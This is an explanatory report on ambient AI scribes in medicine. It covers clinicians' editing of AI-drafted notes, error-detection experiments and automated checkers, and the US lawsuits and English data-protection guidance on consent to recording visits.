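The scribe's vendor measured how much the doctors edited each note by dividing the number of words they added, deleted or replaced by the length of the finished note. Because of technical problems, it could supply figures for only 960 individual notes. The median change was 9.0%. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits.

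A doctor may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because she has not read it, and the vendor's measure is zero in both cases. A mandatory attestation would not reliably distinguish the two cases either. Most of the 143 notes may have been fine, given that 68% of the rated drafts raised no concerns. But if doctors signed all 143 unread, and errors were as common in them as in the rated drafts, about 46 notes with errors would have entered the record, including seven or eight with serious errors.

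Heavy editing is also hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes for which the vendor had data. They were presumably adapting the text to their own style or adding specialist detail. By contrast, the most important correction in Mrs Hale's draft, from 15 mg to 50 mg, would change about 0.3% of a 300-word note.

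Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the share of notes with no edits, because a rise could mean that doctors have become less vigilant. It could also mean that the vendor has improved the product. A hospital would have to compare some of those notes with the recordings to find out which.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii that asked clinicians how much editing each draft needed. They said that 21.1% of 494 drafts needed none. But this pilot also relied on the clinicians' own checks to establish that the notes were safe, so any errors they missed would have made the scribe look safer than it was.

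### Clinicians do correct real mistakes

Much of the editing changes clinical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which covers 200 encounters, the most common edits were to orders such as lab tests (40.0%), to symptoms (30.3%) and to prescriptions (27.3%). Edits to language style were much less common (7.2%). Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the scribe included that conversation in the note.

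Clinicians also restore some of what scribes leave out. Akhlaghi and colleagues compared the transcript, the draft and the final note for 248 visits to the Melbourne emergency department. Clinicians made 872 additions and 271 deletions. Of the additions, 722 (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but missing from the draft. Some of these may reflect a doctor's preference for a fuller note. The researchers did not count what was still missing from the final notes, so their figures do not show what share of the omissions clinicians caught.

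One study cited by O'Kane and colleagues did compare notes before and after review. In notes made by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This improvement may not carry over to AI scribes, whose fluent drafts can make errors harder to spot.

Physicians in the randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies in live use. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.7 for Microsoft's scribe and 2.8 for Nabla's, which the researchers describe as "occasionally". Most of these inaccuracies were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. These averages cannot be converted into an error rate, because physicians may differ on whether "occasionally" means once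 a day or once a month.

The trial recorded one adverse event, a mild one, in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. This offers some reassurance about immediate harm, but two months is too short to reveal harm that emerges later.

### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss only if they know where the errors are. In 2025, Biro's team, which had audited two scribes, ran a separate experiment with known errors, using AI-drafted replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts addressed to fictitious patients and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

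One of the four draft replies misspelled a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited, and only five physicians dealt with the error about the child. Physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Even so, 90% of the participants said the drafts were trustworthy.

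The physicians in the experiment caught roughly a quarter to a third of each type of error, omissions and false statements, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. This doesn't support the expectation that omissions are harder to catch, but the experiment used only four faulty drafts, and the comparison could easily have come out differently with another set.

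The two-thirds figure may not apply to scribes. A clinician who reviews a scribe's draft has just seen the patient and may remember that she never looked at the throat, whereas the physicians in the experiment had no visit to remember. On the other hand, more than a fifth of their drafts contained a significant error, compared with about one in 19 at Davis. People tend to pay less attention when errors are rare, so a clinician who has signed many good drafts may be less alert to an error in the next one. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that a doctor's review will catch nearly every error.

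### Automation bias

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, began in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

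When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had the evidence on the screen, while a doctor who reviews a scribe's draft often has only her memory to compare it with.

Doctors could come to trust a scribe in the same way, after a run of good drafts. Fluent, confident wording might strengthen that trust, but the review found no direct test of this. Raka and colleagues also suggest that doctors can easily accept a finished note without deciding what matters and how the facts fit together, as they would have to if they wrote it themselves.

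This matters most for doctors in training, who are still learning to make those decisions. They also have the strongest incentive to use scribes, because resident physicians in the five-centre US study saved 94 minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled time, about seven times the average. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees practise on AI notes with planted errors and compare how many they thought they had caught with how many they actually caught. Hospitals could use the same exercise to measure what share of errors clinicians catch, which is not yet known for clinicians of any level.

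### Why automated checkers miss omissions

If people overlook errors, a second AI model could read the transcript and the draft and flag problems before the doctor signs. To test how well this works, Fox and colleagues built 495 pairs of notes, each made up of a checked note and a copy with one deliberate flaw. In 293 pairs the copy was missing a fact from the original note, and in the other 202 it had something added or altered.

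The researchers tried eight versions of a checker, all using the same model. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the model gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They then measured paired discrimination, which is how often the checker rated the flawed note worse than the intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. A perfect checker would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

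The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where the worst did no better than chance. The gap remained when the researchers repeated part of the test with a model from a different developer.

Even these scores overstate how well a checker would work in a hospital, which has no intact copy of a faulty note to compare it with. A hospital needs a checker that flags faulty notes and leaves good ones alone. One version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of the intact ones. A doctor who got warnings on about a third of good notes would soon ignore them.

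The likely explanation is that an omission gives the checker nothing to look up. When Mrs Hale's draft says losartan 15 mg, the model can search the transcript for losartan and find 50 mg. But if the draft leaves out the warning about coughing up blood, nothing in it prompts the model to search for that warning. Asking the model whether anything is missing is too open a question to help much.

Rewording the instructions made only a modest difference. Composo, the researchers' company, was using a checker that had been told not to count omissions as errors. Removing that instruction did not help. Telling the model to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the checker still flagged 12.1% of intact notes.

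### Listing the facts first

The checkers improved when the researchers split the task in two. The model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then checks the note for each one. For Mrs Hale, the list would include "return at once if coughing up blood", so the model can search the note for that particular instruction.

The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. When the checker had the list but still gave a single overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Discrimination reached 0.79 when the checker gave a separate verdict on each fact. One missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes an overall score, so the researchers' final rule flags a note if one critical fact is missing.

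The researchers compared this fact-by-fact method with a single long prompt that also tells the model to list the facts first. A program that repeatedly rewrites and tests prompts had produced the long prompt and independently added the listing step. The prompt worked well only after the researchers let the model reason much more before answering.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | What the doctor gets |
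|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary checker (by paired discrimination) | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Fact-by-fact check | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Both methods did better on critical omissions, with the fact-by-fact check catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The single prompt also costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the fact-by-fact check. But it gives only a score, so a doctor who sees a low one has to reread the whole note. The fact-by-fact check can point to a specific omission, such as a missing clindamycin allergy, which the doctor can check in seconds. It is poor at finding invented content, because an invented sentence does not remove any of the facts it looks for. A hospital would therefore need another checker as well.

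Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. The fact-by-fact check flagged none of the 57 notes with this error, and the single prompt flagged four. A checker would likewise count Mrs Hale's penicillin rash as present, although the allergy field is empty.

Performance also changed on notes from real products. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from their count of errors in three scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those with no confirmed error. The fact-by-fact check flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real omissions, because the researchers' count relied on a strict review that rejected most alleged omissions.

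After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes without omissions. If a hospital used it on 1,000 notes and 154 had an omission, the same rate as in the three-product count, it would flag about 50 of those and 44 of the others, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. It would miss the other 104 omissions, so about one in nine unflagged notes would have one. Automation bias could make this worse if doctors came to assume that a note without a warning was complete.

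## Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare: consent to recording under US law

Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, says that his clinic recorded a visit without asking him and that his medical record falsely states he agreed. On 26 November 2025 he sued Sharp HealthCare, which runs the clinic, and he wants to represent its other patients in a class action. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes the case as one of the first known lawsuits over a health system's use of an AI scribe. At least three similar suits followed within about a year, all involving the same scribe, Abridge. By early December 2026 there were no public reports that a court had decided any of these claims or certified a class.

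### The visit and the entry in the chart

Abridge (2025) announced on 10 April 2025 that Sharp had chosen its scribe. In July, Saucedo had a routine physical examination at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic. He alleges that a clinician's device recorded the whole visit and sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it. He says nobody told him about this or gave him a chance to refuse. He found out when he read his notes in the patient portal, where an entry stated that the clinic had "advised" him of the recording and that he had "consented".

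De Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that when Saucedo contacted Sharp, the clinic allegedly apologised and confirmed that it had recorded him. He also asked for the recording to be deleted. According to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, Sharp allegedly answered that it could not have the data deleted promptly because Abridge kept it for 30 days after a visit, but offered to remove or change the note.

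Sharp has not publicly given its account of the visit. It told the San Diego Union-Tribune that "patient safety and privacy are our top priorities at all times" and that it could not comment on pending litigation (Sisson, *Does AI belong in the exam room?*). The case was still open in April 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered it alongside a newer suit.

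If Saucedo is right, the consent entry is an addition, like "throat: no redness" in Mrs Hale's draft, though it probably came from a template rather than the language model. According to De Marco's summary of the complaint, Abridge inserted the sentence automatically, while Medscape Medical News quotes a passage accusing Sharp and its medical groups of using "boilerplate language". Clinicians are supposed to review these notes, so on either account somebody at the clinic seems to have missed or accepted a false statement about the clinic's conduct.

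A consent statement that appears in every note cannot show that a particular patient agreed, and it hides the visits in which the clinician forgot to ask. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025) advises companies to switch off automatic consent text, have staff confirm consent by hand and store that confirmation separately from the note.

The recording would be better evidence of consent, provided that the clinician started it before asking for consent. But a patient who first reads the note after five weeks may find that the audio has been deleted and only the entry remains. Even within the 30 days, a patient may be unable to get the audio. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a judge in Washington State ruled against a patient's right to such recordings.

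Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows $5,000 per violation, so if Sharp recorded 100,000 people once each without consent, damages could reach $500 million. That figure is at the upper end, because some clinicians presumably asked for consent.

Those differences between visits could also make it harder to certify a class. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many, and a judge must first decide whether the members' claims are similar enough to try together. Sharp could argue that the court would have to examine what each clinician said to each patient. Saucedo's lawyers could reply that Sharp had no reliable process for obtaining consent from anyone. If every chart contains the same sentence, Sharp cannot tell from its records which patients actually agreed.

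### Federal law: one participant can consent for everyone

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting a private conversation with a device. Victims can claim up to $10,000, according to Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which began a later case against Sutter Health. But a participant may record the conversation, or let somebody else record it, without asking the others. When Dr Lind switches on the scribe, her own consent is normally enough under this law, even if Mrs Hale doesn't know that the phone on the desk is recording.

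This permission does not apply if someone makes the recording "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, such as an invasion of privacy. Courts generally require the wrongful purpose to be something beyond the recording itself, because otherwise every secret recording that a state's privacy law forbids would also violate federal law. A doctor who recorded a patient to blackmail him would clearly lose the permission.

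Patients would have a much harder time challenging an ordinary scribe, because the clinic can say that it recorded the visit for the lawful purpose of writing a medical note. Patients therefore have reason to allege a second purpose, such as giving identifiable health information to a technology company for the company's own use. Patients have made a similar argument against hospitals whose websites sent data to advertisers, and judges have disagreed about whether a plan to disclose health information unlawfully meets the test.

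### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA does not require a clinic to ask the patient before recording a visit in order to write the note. The law allows clinics to use patient information for treatment, payment and their own operations without special permission, and these uses include documentation. A clinic may also send the information to a vendor if a contract obliges the vendor to protect it. The recording is protected health information, so both the clinic and the vendor must keep it secure.

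The contract also limits what the vendor can do. A vendor may process Mrs Hale's audio to produce Dr Lind's note, but HIPAA does not give it a general right to use identifiable recordings to build products for other customers. The vendor may use some information for its own management and administration, but lawyers disagree about how much product development this covers. Removing everything that identifies the patient is safer, if the contract with the clinic allows it, because HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified information.

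Audio is harder to de-identify than text. One of HIPAA's two de-identification methods requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including voice prints, so cutting Mrs Hale's name out of the audio would not be enough under that method. A vendor could more easily strip the names and dates from a transcript, or use the second method, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

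A clinic that complies with HIPAA must still follow stricter state laws on recording. Abridge's website describes its technology as "100% HIPAA-compliant", and Dayton Children's Hospital gave a similar assurance when a patient's mother sued it. Neither statement addresses the claim that nobody asked for consent. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which only government agencies enforce, and HIPAA Journal notes that the patients suing Sutter do not allege a HIPAA violation.

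### California law: everyone has to agree

California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, so a doctor who records a visit cannot rely on her own consent alone. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any participant wants to keep it among those present, which is true of most medical visits. Each person whose words were unlawfully recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual harm, whichever is greater. They can claim the $5,000 without proving a financial loss.

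Sending the audio to a vendor may also breach a second state law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which generally forbids a clinic to disclose medical information without the patient's written authorisation. The authorisation must identify, among other things, the recipient, the purpose and an end date. The act also prescribes a font size, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. If a clinic negligently releases a patient's information, the patient can claim $1,000 without proving harm.

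The claim under the confidentiality act looks weaker than the one about recording. The patients suing Sutter quote the act's rule up to the word "authorization", but the sentence goes on to refer to exceptions. One exception covers companies that process medical data or provide administrative services for a clinic, and a scribe vendor arguably does both. The exception fits less well if the vendor also uses the recordings for its own purposes.

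The $1,000 claim faces another obstacle from an earlier case against Sutter. After a thief stole a computer holding about four million patients' records, a California appeals court ruled in 2014 that the patients had no claim under the act unless someone had looked at the information. Saucedo alleges that Abridge's employees could review recordings, but not that any of them listened to his. A court would have to decide whether processing by software is enough.

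### Why the counts of all-party states differ

Published counts of states with California's kind of rule range from 11 to 16. The 11 usually listed are California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Both counts can be right because the count of 16 includes states with mixed rules, where the consent requirement depends on how the conversation takes place or who records it.

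Neither number tells a clinic what to do in its own examination rooms. Three states show the difficulty:

| State | On the usual list of 11? | Visit in person | Visit by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Yes | One participant's consent is enough | Everyone must consent |
| Oregon | No | Everyone must be told | One participant's consent is enough |
| Connecticut | No | One participant's consent is enough | Everyone must consent or receive notice |

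A clinic that relied on the list of 11 would ask for consent in Nevada, where the law does not require it for in-person visits, and might say nothing in Oregon, where the clinic must tell everyone present about the recording. Michigan's statute appears to require everyone's consent, but a state appeals court decided in 1982 that participants may record their own conversations. That decision might not protect a vendor that a court regarded as an outsider to the conversation.

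States on the list also differ in what they accept as consent. In Washington, one participant can obtain consent by announcing the recording to the others, as long as the announcement is recorded too. Massachusetts prohibits secret recording, so a patient who knows about the scribe and keeps talking will have a weak claim. California and Pennsylvania require actual consent, although a court can sometimes infer it from what a person knew and did.

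Remote visits can involve two states' laws. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to calls with clients in California that a brokerage's office in Georgia had recorded, although Georgia requires only one participant's consent. A doctor in Ohio who sees a patient in California by video should probably follow California's rule.

### Whether the vendor is a tool or a listener

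A clinic can argue that a scribe is a note-taking tool, like a tape recorder, and that only the clinician has recorded anything. Patients' lawyers describe the vendor as an outside company that listens to the conversation. American judges have mostly considered this question in cases about websites and phone calls, under a separate section of California's privacy act that forbids outsiders from tapping a communication. Participants are exempt from that section, so a company that merely operates a participant's tool may be exempt too.

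In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in northern California accepted the tool argument. A software company had recorded what visitors did on a weight-loss website and stored the data for the website's owner, and the plaintiffs did not allege that the company used the data for itself. Two years later, in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, another judge of the same court thought that a vendor able to use the data for its own purposes was more than a tool, whether or not it had done so.

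A court then applied the stricter test to AI transcription in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). People who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose software transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the companies' agents. Google pointed to contract terms that barred it from training AI models on the calls without its customers' permission. The judge let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls in that way. This early ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law. Simpson's *Dressing old laws in class-action suits* discusses the wider group of suits that apply federal and Californian wiretap law to AI transcription. *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026) warns companies that lawyers and regulators are using such older laws because few states have laws written for AI.

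The advantage of the stricter test is that patients can meet it before seeing the vendor's internal records, which show what it actually did with the audio. But almost any company that stores recordings on its own servers is technically capable of using them, so if technical ability alone were enough, the exemption for tools would cover very few modern products. It might be better to ask whether the contract allows the vendor to use the recordings for itself, though *Ambriz* suggests that even a contractual ban may not end a case early.

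The tool argument would help a Californian clinic less with in-person visits than this debate suggests. The patients in the Sutter case rely on the section about recording confidential conversations, which applies to participants as well as outsiders. Even if Abridge were only a tape recorder, Dr Lind would still have needed everyone's permission to switch it on. The argument would be more useful to Abridge if someone sued the company, or to a clinic accused of disclosing medical information to an outsider.

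A vendor's use of the audio for its own purposes matters under each of the laws above. It can give patients evidence of a wrongful purpose under federal law, and it weakens the vendor's claim to be only a processor under California's confidentiality act. Under HIPAA, it may require the patient's written authorisation. Patients also need to know about this use, because someone who agrees to a tool that helps the doctor write a note may not have agreed to help a company develop software.

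There is little public evidence of what Abridge does with its customers' recordings. Sisson found a 2020 statement in which the company said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of transcribed, de-identified conversations from patients who had given informed consent. It was unclear whether Abridge also trained later models on conversations from hospitals that use its product, and the company did not respond to his questions.

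### Three more suits over the same scribe

The later cases differ in the law that applies and in how much the patients say about the vendor's own use of the recordings.

| Defendant | Date | Where | State's rule for visits in person | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | Filed 26 November 2025 | San Diego Superior Court | Everyone must consent | No request for consent, and a false entry in the chart |
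| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Filed 8 April 2026 | Federal court, northern California | Everyone must consent | No system for obtaining consent |
| Allegheny Health Network | Reported 5 November 2026 | Pennsylvania | Everyone must consent | Recording visits violates the state's wiretap law |
| Dayton Children's Hospital | Reported 27 November 2026 | Federal court, Ohio | One participant's consent is enough | No notice, and use of recordings to improve Abridge's products |

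In *Washington v. Sutter Health*, two patients of Sutter and one of MemorialCare, another California health system, make broader claims than Saucedo but give less detail. They say their visits took place within the previous six months, but their account does not explain how they learned of the recordings. They allege that neither system made clinicians follow a standard script or gave patients a reliable signal that they were being recorded. Their proposed class includes patients whom the clinics recorded after they refused consent.

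Potter Handy, the patients' law firm, alleges that the recordings may have been used for "model improvement", but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet prove. The patients did not sue Abridge. The one-party rule is an obstacle to their federal claim, and the complaint leaves it out of its summary of the Wiretap Act. The federal claim affects the size of the case because the patients want to represent people nationwide as well as a smaller group of Californians, and only the Californians can use the state's recording and confidentiality laws.

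The Pennsylvania case involves a different all-party consent law. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the allegation that healthcare providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretap act. The tool argument may be especially weak there because a federal appeals court found in *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts* (2022) that the act has no general exemption for participants in a conversation. The act allows damages of at least $1,000, less than California's $5,000 but still a large sum across many thousands of visits.

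Recent rulings on hospital websites suggest that the outcome may depend on how precisely patients describe what was recorded. In February 2026 a judge dismissed patients' claim under the Pennsylvania act over searches they had typed into a health system's website, because they had not given enough specifics, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row* reports that another federal judge let state wiretap claims proceed against a different hospital. Patients suing over a scribe should find it easier to be specific, because the scribe's note gives the date of the visit and much of what they said.

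Highmark Health, the parent of Allegheny Health Network and its 14 hospitals, also runs a health insurer. Abridge (2025) described plans to use its technology during the visit for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment before it will pay. This may spare patients a long wait. But a patient who agrees to a recording for the doctor's note may not expect it to be used in an insurance decision, so a request for consent ought to mention this use.

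The Dayton case is the only one of the four from a one-party consent state. According to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), a mother suing as Jane Doe alleges that the hospital used Abridge during her two children's visits and that "no one told them, before or during the visit", that it was recording. The children's care included mental health services, where recordings can be especially sensitive. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) covers the spread of AI recording in mental health care.

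In Ohio, a clinician's own consent normally makes the recording lawful, so the missing notice alone may not win the plaintiff's case under the wiretap laws. That makes her other allegation, that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products, particularly important. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports that the complaint calls families' private disclosures "raw materials" for AI. The plaintiff also alleges that when the hospital asked parents for consent, it sometimes did not mention the training of AI models.

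Ohio's wiretap law, like the federal one, has an exception for criminal or tortious purposes. The mother's lawyers might find a suitable tort in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital*, a 1999 Ohio Supreme Court decision that lets patients sue a hospital that discloses their medical information to an outsider without permission. They would still have to show that the hospital recorded the visits in order to make such a disclosure. If the hospital recorded them to produce a note, and Abridge's use of the audio was a by-product, a court could well decide that the exception does not apply. She could also sue over the disclosure directly, and that claim would not depend on why the hospital recorded the visits.

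The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and uses secure technology that complies with HIPAA. The parties may disagree about how widely the hospital used the scribe. According to the complaint, Abridge was in all of the hospital's clinics as of May 2025, but local television reported at about that time that a quarter of its clinicians were using it. Both could be true if every clinic had the software but most clinicians had not started using it.

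Van Alstin also writes that the case "has been awarded class-action status". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the suit was only days old and a judge normally certifies a class after months of argument and evidence. The mother has proposed a class, as the patients in the other cases have.

### Mrs Hale's visit under three forms of consent

If Mrs Hale's visit, with her daughter in the room, takes place in Ohio, Dr Lind's decision to switch on the scribe satisfies the one-party rule for everything the three of them say to one another. The recording is lawful even if there is no sign or consent form and nobody asks Mrs Hale or her daughter for permission.

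Dr Lind's own consent no longer covers the recording if she leaves the room to fetch a leaflet while the phone on her desk keeps recording. Mrs Hale and her daughter are then talking privately, and neither has agreed to be recorded. Unless they know the scribe is still on, the clinic may have recorded a conversation without any participant's consent, which is unlawful even in a one-party state such as Ohio. Asking for permission at the start therefore has some legal value there, as well as being good manners.

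In California, the clinic needs consent from both women. The next table compares three ways of getting it.

| Form of consent | Does it cover recording Mrs Hale? | Does it cover recording her daughter? | Does it cover the vendor's own use of the audio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in the waiting room | Perhaps, if she read it and stayed | Perhaps, but she may never have seen it | Very unlikely |
| General form signed at registration | Yes, if it clearly mentions recording | No, because she signed nothing | Only if it describes that use and meets the rules for written authorisation |
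| Spoken request at the start of the visit | Yes, if she agrees | Yes, if Dr Lind asks her too and she agrees | No, if the request mentions only the note |

The sign is the weakest of the three. The clinic would argue that Mrs Hale knew about the recording, stayed for her appointment and so agreed by her conduct. It could also argue that nobody who had read the sign could reasonably expect an unrecorded conversation. Both arguments require proof that she noticed and understood the sign. Her daughter may have parked the car and walked straight to the examination room without seeing it.

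Consent is easier to prove with a signed form, but the form may not mention recording. Many patients sign a form to confirm that they have received the clinic's privacy notice, which describes how the clinic handles information under HIPAA. Abridge's website refers patients to their own provider's notice, but the Sharp notice that Sisson found was dated 14 April 2003, long before AI scribes existed. Even a form that clearly describes the scribe doesn't affect the daughter's rights, and Mrs Hale may have signed it a year ago with a pile of other papers. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that patients should give consent separately from that paperwork and be able to withdraw it.

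A spoken request works best for the recording itself, because Dr Lind can see who is in the room. Abridge suggests telling the patient that the tool "records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and asking whether that is all right. The microphone won't pick up a nod, just as it didn't pick up Mrs Hale's head shake about fever, so Dr Lind should wait for a spoken yes from each woman and ask again if another relative arrives halfway through. A doctor in Wisconsin told Medscape Medical News that he puts the device where the patient can see it and pauses it when somebody wants to keep part of the conversation private.

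Abridge's sample wording is clear about the recording and the note, but it does not mention that the audio goes to another company, how long that company keeps it or whether its staff can listen. If Abridge wanted to use the audio to improve its products, Mrs Hale's yes would be poor evidence that she had agreed to that. A spoken yes also cannot replace the written authorisation that California's confidentiality act requires when no exception applies.

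A clinic could address most of these gaps with a specific form and a spoken request. UC San Diego Health, which uses Nabla's scribe, told Sisson that it obtains written consent from patients once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. The form can name the vendor, state when the audio will be deleted and include a separate question about product development, so that a patient can refuse that use but still accept the scribe. The spoken request covers the daughter and gives Mrs Hale a chance to change her mind on a day when she would rather not have something recorded.

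## England's health service: recording under data protection law

In England, Dr Lind would have to tell Mrs Hale about the scribe at the start of the visit and leave it off if Mrs Hale objected, but she would not need signed or spoken consent before switching it on. This rule comes from NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in spring 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient information, contributed to the guidance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

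### Why English law does not require a yes

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, but NHS England expects clinics to rely on another, "public task", which covers work that public bodies do in the public interest. Health information needs a second justification, and providing health care is one. A clinic can therefore record a patient to write the clinical note without asking for consent, much as it keeps the patient's medical record without asking. HIPAA doesn't require consent for this either, but American clinics must also follow their state's recording law.

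Consent does matter under the common law duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions. A doctor generally may not share what a patient says in confidence unless the patient agrees or there is another strong justification. This agreement can be implied. For example, a patient who accepts a referral to a specialist implicitly agrees that the specialist may read the referral letter.

NHS England applies the same reasoning to scribes, provided the clinician tells the patient. The technology is so new that clinics cannot assume patients know about it. If Dr Lind forgets to mention the scribe, Mrs Hale has no chance to object, and it is hard to see how her silence could count as agreement. Posters and privacy notices are meant to supplement what the clinician says. NHS England expects that clinicians may eventually be able to stop telling patients who already know about the scribe.

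Some professional advice is stricter. The Medical Protection Society, which advises and defends doctors, says they should get informed consent before using a scribe and document that consent, especially if the tool shares personal data with another company (Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*). NHS England's advice is not entirely consistent. Its separate guidance for organisations adopting scribes, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, suggests teaching staff "how to gain permission from patients".

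*Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of general practitioners, found that 63% of scribe users already routinely sought patients' consent. These doctors reported that no more than 10% of patients declined. Asking every patient would therefore probably prevent few recordings.

### What the patient hears, and what happens if she refuses

NHS England offers clinicians a short script for telling patients that the tool records the conversation and takes notes, that the clinician will review the notes, and that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". The script then refers the patient to the privacy notice.

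The script does not tell the patient that she can refuse, which is a serious gap because the argument for implied consent depends on her being able to object. Clinics may explain the right to object in writing instead, so Mrs Hale might learn of it only if she reads the privacy notice. The script also doesn't mention that another company may process the audio.

If Mrs Hale objects, Dr Lind may explain the disadvantages, such as having less time to talk, but must then respect her decision. A clinic can sometimes override a formal objection under the UK GDPR if it has compelling grounds, but the duty of confidentiality still prevents it from using the scribe once the patient has said no. A refusal halfway through the visit applies only from then on, although Mrs Hale could still object to the clinic storing what it had already recorded.

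The guidance covers scribes used for a patient's own care. Different requirements apply to using recordings to develop or train AI products, and clinics should ensure that the supplier does not use patient data for anything beyond that care. An English clinic therefore could not rely on the spoken notice to justify the product development alleged in the Dayton lawsuit.

Patients have a right to copies of the recording and transcript while the clinic or supplier holds them, and the clinic must pause deletion when it receives a request. This right may last only a few hours. If Dr Lind approves the note on the afternoon of the appointment and the software then deletes the audio, a request the following week will come too late. But NHS England allows clinics to keep recordings for longer to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy.

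### Who is responsible for the note

The clinician who uses the scribe is responsible for the accuracy of the record. NHS England tells clinicians to check the notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review, and to correct mistakes before saving the notes. They should also consider whether information about other people belongs in the record. Dr Lind would have to decide whether to keep the daughter's asthma as family history or delete it.

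NHS England recommends adding a line to the finished document saying that an AI scribe helped write it, which would give the next doctor some warning.

The hospital or practice can also be liable. NHS England warns that there is little case law on AI, but that an NHS organisation's duty of care to its patients may be "non-delegable", meaning it cannot pass the duty to somebody else. In that case, if a wrong dose in a note harmed Mrs Hale, she could claim against the clinic even if the software caused the error. The clinic could try to recover the money from the supplier, and its chances would depend partly on the contract.

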